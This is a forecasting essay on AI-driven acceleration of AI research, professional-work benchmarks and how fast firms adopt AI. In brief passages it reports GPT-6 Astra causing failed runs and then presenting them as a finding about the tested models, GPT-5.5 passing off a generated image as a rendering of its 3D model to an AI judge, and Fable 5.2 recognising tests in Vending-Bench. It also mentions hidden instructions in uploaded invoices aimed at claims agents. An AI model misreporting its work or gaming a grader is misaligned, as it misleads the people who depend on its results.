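pace of software progress = constant × L^0.55 × K^0.45

L is research labor, including AI's contribution, and K is compute for experiments. If L rises twelvefold and K stays the same, software progress becomes 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast.

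Larger training runs also contribute to progress, and more productive researchers do not make chips arrive any sooner. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms account for about 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in tenfold steps. The overall pace is then:

overall pace = 0.56 + 0.44 × speed-up in software progress

| Labor uplift | Software progress | Overall pace |
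|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| 6x | 2.7x | 1.7x |
| 12x | 3.9x | 2.3x |

These calculations are rough, and the exponents are guesses, but they show why a labor uplift does not speed up AI progress by the same factor. Doubling the uplift from six to 12 raises the overall pace by only about a third.

The reported uplift is probably too high. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees answered them with little effort. In its review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had also criticized a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. When Anthropic published a fourfold productivity figure for Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

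People can easily overestimate, in good faith, how much AI speeds up their work. Suppose a researcher has an agent draw 40 charts in the time she would have needed for four. Without AI she would have drawn the four most useful ones, so her research has sped up by less than the tenfold increase in charts suggests.

Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, applied several standard economic models to this figure. All of them put the uplift from coding agents above 2, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. For instance, if code contributes to research with an exponent of one third and everything else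 stays the same, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output. The condition is a big assumption, because code written by AI may well be longer.

A randomized trial avoids these problems by comparing similar tasks done with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI allowed, but afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

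The slowdown is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026, which are far better, but the developers' misjudgment is still relevant. They thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their twelvefold uplift would really be eightfold, and the overall pace in the calculation above would fall from 2.3 to just under 2. Their error could easily be larger, since hardly any of them have recently done the work without AI for comparison.

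METR ran into this difficulty when it tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR’s developer productivity research* that developers had become so reliant on AI that they would not join the group working without it. Their way of working had also changed, so timing them on one task at a time no longer made sense. METR believes that AI's benefit to programmers has grown but cannot measure it reliably with this design. The developers who refuse to work without AI are probably those who gain most from it, so a trial that leaves them out would understate the effect.

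METR could only compare Anthropic with its own past, because no similar company works without AI. Deciding how much of the acceleration AI caused therefore takes more judgment than measuring the acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic's pace has doubled, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be multiplying its pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

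That is slightly below the factor of 2 in Anthropic's threshold, if the threshold counts only AI's contribution. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but do not explain why it has lasted. But METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot tell how METR separated AI's contribution from the rest.

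METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli argued in a critique published on November 28 that Anthropic could also have bought more compute for experiments. It would have had good reason to, because researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

This follows from the formula, because software progress has to become about 3.3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labor did this alone, the uplift would have to be almost ninefold. If compute for experiments grew in proportion to labor, an uplift of 3.3 would be enough. Labor by itself would then have made software progress only 1.9 times as fast, about 40% of the increase.

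This version has the advantage of not relying on the staff polls. Anthropic could also have afforded the extra compute. Todd (2026) writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. But Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and METR may have seen figures that contradict it. One could also argue that the extra experiments should count towards AI's contribution, since Anthropic would not have wanted so many without AI.

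Whether the acceleration would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing matters more than how credit for it is divided. It could continue if it comes from AI labor alone, but it would weaken if it also needs matching growth in compute.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes Anthropic's doubled pace as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of compute will hold back automated research. He argues that labor increased and progress sped up without running into that limit. That conclusion does not follow if compute for experiments also increased. Davidson still considers it plausible that compute will become a constraint later. He also makes a good point against skeptics of AI's contribution. If AI didn't cause the faster progress, it must have become easier to improve for some other reason, such as reinforcement learning, and that would also favor an early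 date.

METR saw no significant limit in algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Its outlook also ends in late 2027, before the slowdown in investment that would do most to push transformative AI past 2034.

### How much research AI does on its own

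Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Further acceleration depends heavily on that shift, because a researcher who must direct and check every agent can supervise only a limited number.

Anthropic tracks the shift with its R&D Automation Index. In September 2026, it reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

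Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is too small to explain a doubled pace. If Claude did that share of the work without taking up any of people's time, they could spend all of it on the remaining 74% and get about 1.35 times as much done. Most of any larger speedup must come from help with work that people still lead, which matches what the staff told METR.

The growth from 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so his dates look too early, especially the later one.

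OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and its other data suggest the claim is generous. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. If that was still true in October, when the success rate at that length was about 35%, the agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks unaided. Agents with that record would need a lot of supervision, though a company can run thousands of copies and keep the results that work.

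Checking which results work is itself difficult in open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, the part of research that is easiest to check, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are older than those METR studied at Anthropic.

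Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes, which also seems hard to reconcile with a company making two years of progress in one.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can benefit greatly from an agent that often fails, as long as its failures are quick to notice. If she spends a minute instructing the agent and another checking its work, and it succeeds half the time on jobs that would take her an hour, she saves an average of 28 minutes per attempt. Naam's figures are a better argument against fully automated research arriving soon than against the acceleration METR measured. He could not test that acceleration directly, because Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on its agents' real work.

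## Why strong test results may not mean automating a whole job

A researcher who gives an agent an hour's work at a time still decides what the work should be and notices when it has gone wrong. To automate most of an ordinary firm's work, AI would have to do much of that too.

GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test models, includes a task close to the work of a fraud investigator at the insurer. As *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes it, the model receives two field investigators' reports and some images, and has to compile a report on an insurance claim.

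An insurance fraud investigator's job starts before the task a test would cover and continues after it. She chooses a few claims to pursue out of hundreds, and nobody tells her how suspicious a claim must be. A colleague once warned her that a certain repair shop pads its invoices, which no file records. She phones claimants, waits weeks for a police report, agrees with a lawyer on what evidence will stand up in court, and sometimes inspects the car. She recognizes a staged accident because she has seen how earlier cases ended. She is also held responsible if she accuses an honest customer.

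Test designers deliberately leave out most of the context that real work depends on. According to Second Thoughts, the designers of one group of METR's tasks acknowledged that real engineers usually rely on context that is hard to write down.

### The tests closest to paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them work that freelancers had already done for clients, including product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

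In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports the figures Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

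Better testing conditions explain some of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little useful software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize their work. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an early round of these improvements, so much of the later gain probably comes from the models.

The odds of success rose about 27-fold in a year. At the same pace, another 13-fold rise would bring the best agent to a 90% success rate around September 2027. But the last projects may be the hardest. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

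*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks typical of 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare each model's work with a professional's. The best model in the first round matched or beat the professional just under half the time, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro did so 74% of the time. But the tasks are fairly short. The median public task takes an expert 2.3 hours and comes with a single reference file, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also uses longer assignments, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor.

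Staff at Epoch AI ran a more direct test by giving AI their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported this as a finding about the models. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right and Epoch now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

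METR has found a similar gap in software. In 2025, it had an agent attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as is. In a larger comparison in 2026, maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Both studies used models that are now old.

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is the test closest to running a business. An agent manages a simulated vending-machine company for a year and tries to end with as much money as possible. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports Andon Labs' finding that Fable 5.2 did poorly. It paid 40% more for its stock, placed orders too small to earn bulk discounts and had trouble with memory. It also suspected, correctly, that supplier failures and customer complaints were tests, so its caution may reveal little about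 how it would run a real shop.

### Why the scores disagree

Brand and Burnham compared the best scores on three of these professional tests in February 2026. APEX-Agents consists of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| Test | Best score | Average human time | Main output | Files provided | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 74% | 7 hours | Documents and spreadsheets | Only what the task needs | Experts compare with a professional's work |
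| APEX-Agents | 30% | 2 hours | Text | Many irrelevant files too | AI checks a list of facts |
| Remote Labor Index | 4% | 29 hours | Images, video and 3D models | Only what the task needs | People compare with a freelancer's work |

Claude Opus 4.6 achieved both the 30% and the 4%. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer, so the length of the work does not explain the difference. Models still cannot do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long coding projects in minutes. This is a reason to be wary of applying time horizons outside software.

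The type of output matters more. An agent can check a memo by rereading it, but to check a bathroom design it has to open the 3D model, look at it from several sides and notice if a wall is in the wrong place.

Scores also depend on how a test is graded. On OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, Fable 5.2 scores 89% with partial credit and 55% without it, according to Zvi. Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index but lower than Opus 5.5 on a version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs with an AI judge.

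AI judges can be badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%, so the humans rejected at least 56% of the work the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made an attractive picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of rendering its crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

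Test results also depend on which occupations are tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. It tests only fields where advanced AI is most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. This suits tracking the best models, but GDPval's broader selection is more useful for predicting when an insurer could automate its office.

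Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that benchmarks systematically miss what is hard about a job. Their best-known example is that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, quotes Narayanan making the same point about AI's hardest problems in general.

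The Remote Labor Index partly answers this criticism, because it is meant to test whole pieces of paid work and scores have still risen quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that it leaves out clients and colleagues. Epoch's results also support their view, since the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index still did not meet its standard for employees.

### How errors compound

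A job also consists of many steps that depend on one another. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed at a 20-step investigation only 36% of the time (0.95^20) if any error ruins the result. Checking raises that rate a great deal if the agent gets one more attempt at a step whenever a check finds an error.

| Share of errors the check finds | Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
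|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

This assumes a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If half the errors occur on steps the agent can never get right, even perfect checks and unlimited attempts cannot raise the total above 60%.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, has used the compounding argument against language models in general. He argued that they write one word at a time, and if each word has some chance of taking an answer off course, long answers will almost certainly go wrong. The argument fails when a model can find and repair its mistakes. In an Anthropic experiment described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts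 up on a laptop. The project would have been hopeless if errors had accumulated without being corrected. However, an agent can check a program by running it, which it cannot do with a fraud accusation.

Toby Ord turned compounding into a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

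p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, which acts like a half-life. The 80% horizon is about a third of h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 80% reliable on five-hour tasks but 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes.

METR's figures do not fit this well. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, for example, and METR measured 27. Another curve fits better:

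p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people, and quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that the risk probably falls.

The original model gives a 0.1% chance of success on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon. A κ of 0.7 raises that to 3%, and the value for humans raises it to 20%. Long tasks therefore look more achievable than Ord first thought, but high reliability looks harder. For the agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a κ of 0.7 shrinks the 99% horizon from 14 minutes to about two.

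*Within-task hazards of AI agents* warns that the curve may not show agents becoming steadier as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours. After five hours, 96% of the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, so the average risk of failure has fallen even though the risk within each task is constant. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can show whether agents become steadier or the harder tasks have dropped out. METR's finding that GPT-5 always fails on some tasks near its horizon suggests that differences between tasks matter a lot. If so, the insurer could hand over the kinds of claims an agent always gets right and keep its staff on the others.

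Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving software team, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents would need about a decade to work like employees. He argued from his experience with self-driving cars that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and that reaching 99.9% takes as much again. His estimate points to around 2035, just after the 2034 date in this forecast.

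The results from 2026 are consistent with his view. OpenAI says that on a test of financial and other data analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so its accuracy on a single attempt must be between 62.5% and 91%. But most office work tolerates more errors than driving does, and AI needs only to match the error rate of the staff who do it now.

As in AI research, an agent that needs constant checking can still save a lot of labor. Suppose the fraud investigator takes ten hours to write a report and two to check one, and rewrites any report that fails. If the agent succeeds 16% of the time, she spends an average of 10.4 hours per report, more than if she worked without it. At 41%, she spends 7.9 hours. At 95%, she spends only 2.5, which saves three-quarters of her time on reports without automating her whole job. Brand and Burnham expect high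 benchmark scores to have this sort of effect, with people spending more of their time on planning, delegating and checking.

Two hours may not be enough for checking, though, because the investigator has no correct report to compare against. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index needed only 11.4 minutes per project on average, but they had the freelancer's version for comparison.

### Learning on the job

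Patel thinks the biggest gap is that models do not learn from experience as employees do, an ability researchers call continual learning. He argued in a 2025 essay that people become valuable by picking up a firm's preferences and correcting their own mistakes over months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it begins each assignment with the same abilities. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does. If that happened in 2032, firms would have only two years to adopt it before the end of 2034.

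An AI agent can substitute written notes for learning on the job by keeping a file of past mistakes and reading it before each assignment. This works when someone can put the lesson into words. For example, if one copy of an agent handling insurance claims records that a repair shop pads its invoices, every copy can use that note, but a feel for which claimants are lying is much harder to write down.

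Recent evidence is mixed on how much agents are limited by not learning on the job. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year, even though agents learned nothing from one project to the next. Many freelance jobs evidently need little experience with a particular client. But at Epoch, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even after receiving many examples of the institute's style, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart. Agents also had trouble with memory in Vending-Bench, which is a much longer assignment.

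Models can also misunderstand what someone wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user asked for, a problem he had thought was in the past. Most tests give an agent one set of instructions and no one to ask when it is unsure, while a new employee can ask for clarification.

### Physical work

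LeCun's more lasting objection is that models learn too little about the physical world from text. He has argued that AI needs video and other sensory data to learn how objects behave and what its actions will cause.

Results from November 2026 weaken this argument somewhat. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. In the company's demonstrations, Fable 5.2 controlled real robots as they solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap.

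Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and in simulation a robot never wears out or damages anything. An agent can redo a bad report, but it can't undo the damage when a real robot falls through a customer's roof. Robots also have to be cheap enough to compete with the inspector, and better software only partly speeds up manufacturing and maintaining them.

Builders and restaurants could not automate most of their work without capable robots, but robots hardly matter to an insurer, because most of its staff work at desks. Whether AI can do most of an ordinary firm's work by 2034 therefore depends partly on which kind of firm counts as ordinary, and a restaurant warrants a later estimate than an insurer.

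### Could automated research close the gaps?

Automated researchers could help most with gaps that call for better methods. An AI company can measure on its own computers whether a model remembers a lesson after a thousand assignments or notices a misplaced wall in a 3D drawing. Continual learning may be one of these gaps. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* argued that AGI within three or four years would require about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, and that continual learning would probably have to be one of them. Faster research makes that pace more plausible.

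Closing other gaps requires information that AI companies do not have. They can buy samples of finished work cheaply. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per sample, so 100,000 would cost about $4 million. But a finished report does not include the investigator's phone calls, the leads she dropped or what a colleague told her over lunch.

Some of the missing information takes time to produce, however fast the researchers are. If a fraud case takes six months to resolve, an insurer can follow 10,000 cases at once but still has to wait six months to learn how they end. Five rounds of learning from results, one after another, would take two and a half years. The insurer's archive of closed cases would shorten this, but it doesn't include what investigators would have found in the claims they never examined.

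Simulated firms could replace some of this experience, but an agent might learn the quirks of the simulation instead of how a real business works. Fable 5.2's suspicion of its vending-machine suppliers is an early sign of this problem.

The best source may be employees who correct the agents they use. When the investigator rewrites an agent's report, she leaves a record of what was wrong with it. To learn from that record, an AI company needs the insurer's permission, and the insurer has to start using agents before they are good enough to replace anyone.

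## How fast firms put AI to work

Suppose an AI company releases a system in January 2030 that can write fraud reports as reliably as an insurer's investigators, and for less money. The insurer would not settle any extra claims that month, because several slower steps have to happen first.

Getting access is the quick step, because the insurer already rents software from a cloud company and could turn on the system the same day if the price fits its budget.

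Its security staff then have to approve the system. Claims files contain medical records and bank details, so the reviewers need to know where the data will go and whether a claimant could hide instructions for the agent in an uploaded invoice. The review might take a week, but a small team with a long queue could take months to get to it.

Integration means connecting the agent to the claims database, which may be decades old. The pace depends on the condition of that software and on how much of the investigators' knowledge is written down.

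Managers also have to redesign the work. If the agent drafts a report in ten minutes and an investigator spends two hours checking it, the backlog moves from writing to checking. The insurer could check only one report in ten, but its managers would first want evidence that the unchecked reports are sound. Gathering that evidence could take months, because some fraud cases take six months to resolve.

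Staff numbers may change even more slowly. If a tenth of the investigators leave each year and the insurer replaces none of them, halving the department takes more than six years. Layoffs are faster, but the insurer cannot easily rehire the investigators if the agent makes costly mistakes.

Liability can delay any of these steps. If the agent wrongly accuses a customer, the customer may sue the insurer. The insurer's lawyers will advise caution until courts have decided a few such cases, which takes years.

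If access takes a month, security review six months, and integration a year, and redesign and the first staff changes take another 18 months, the insurer's output changes about three years after the release, in early 2033. These durations are guesses. A better system released in 2031 would take much less time to adopt, because the insurer would already have the permissions and connections, and its staff would be used to checking an agent's work. Likewise, firms that use mediocre agents in 2027 will be able to adopt good ones sooner.

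### The argument for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label allows for large effects. They separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in the legal journal Jotwell gives an example: building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. AI companies can speed up invention by themselves, but diffusion depends on how fast people and organizations change, which took decades with earlier general-purpose technologies.

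Factory electrification is the standard example. *Парадоксът на 2026* (24 Chasa, 2026) retells the economist Paul David's account, in which electricity raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after it became available. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand near the shaft. Owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners would tear down a usable one. David estimated that motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1899 and took another two decades to reach half.

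Reorganization can even make productivity look worse for a while. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm designs new procedures, cleans up its data and retrains its staff, it is investing, but statisticians count little of this as output. In simplified form:

measured productivity = Y / L

true productivity = (Y + I) / L

Y is the output that statisticians count, I is the value of the uncounted investment and L is labor. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 1,000 employees spend a year redesigning how it handles claims. The insurer settles 10% fewer claims, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, even though those 100 people were building something useful. If the new procedures later let the same staff settle 30% more claims than before, measured productivity rises sharply, and its graph looks like a J. After adjusting for uncounted investment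 tied to computers and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US productivity in 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figures showed.

The J-curve is hard to use as evidence while a firm is at the bottom of it, because a firm that is reorganizing wisely can report the same flat profits as one that is wasting money on AI.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from a quarter to almost nine-tenths. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which has the best sample. The Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups and surveys about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

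The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". That wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Bureau then asked about use "in any of its business functions". With the new wording, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

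On October 19, following a presidential order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI". The share of firms answering yes fell to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share saying yes rose from 27% to 28%, so the dip was probably due more to the new name than to a change in use.

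Other measures are much higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys executives in four countries. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of small firms, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses records of what businesses pay for.

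| Source | Sample | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | About 200,000 US employers contacted every two weeks | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| St. Louis Fed | Businesses in payment records | Paying for an AI product or service | Over half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
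| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | 2,473 graduates of its US small-business program | The business uses AI | 86% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 respondents worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers ask. The Census Bureau's headline figure gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. By October 2026, according to Willison, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using it. Goldman's graduates and McKinsey's respondents are probably keener on AI than most managers.

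If the odds that a US firm uses AI keep growing at the rate they did between November 2025 and October 2026, half of firms will use it by the end of 2028 and 90% by mid-2033. But the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user even if it only uses a chatbot to write advertisements.

Firms that use AI still use it in limited ways. Of those that Bonney and colleagues found using AI, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Only 15% of the Goldman graduates had fully integrated AI into their core operations. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. 24 Chasa describes an October revision with nearly 9,000 executives, in which 78% of firms used AI and executives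 credited it with adding only about 0.2% a year to productivity.

McKinsey's survey shows more large firms scaling up agents, which McKinsey defines as systems that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. Among respondents at organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling up agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. At smaller organizations it stayed at 22%. Of all respondents, 37% attributed at least some of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier.

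About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others, as one would expect from David's history of the factories. However, the group has only 92 members, McKinsey sells advice on redesigning workflows, and firms that were already doing well may have had more money to reorganize.

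### From more code to finished software

Programming is a good test of how much gains on individual tasks improve the finished product, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

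The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. Two other methods, which average over short and long use, gave gains below 20%, but He and colleagues think these understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising for months afterwards.

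Code review became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which doubled each reviewer's load. The company responded by having AI review code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is mildly reassuring, but it would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years.

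The company was also an unusually favorable place to use AI, with no limits on spending. By April 2026, it was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code alone.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers using the full range of AI tools, including agents that work unsupervised, saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

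Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human work at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. If we use that value in the constant-elasticity formula for research labor and compute, with equal weights, 2.8 times as much code with unchanged human effort would raise output at the next stage by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. More code would then add almost nothing, and further gains would depend on AI also taking over review and release. The company studied by He and colleagues had started to do that within a year.

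Customers may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The data exclude software that firms write for themselves, and some of the extra work may have gone into that. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product or feature because it could build one with coding agents.

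### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

People who expect early adoption think electrification is a poor guide because AI reaches firms over networks they already have, it can help install itself, and new firms built around it can take customers from slower adopters.

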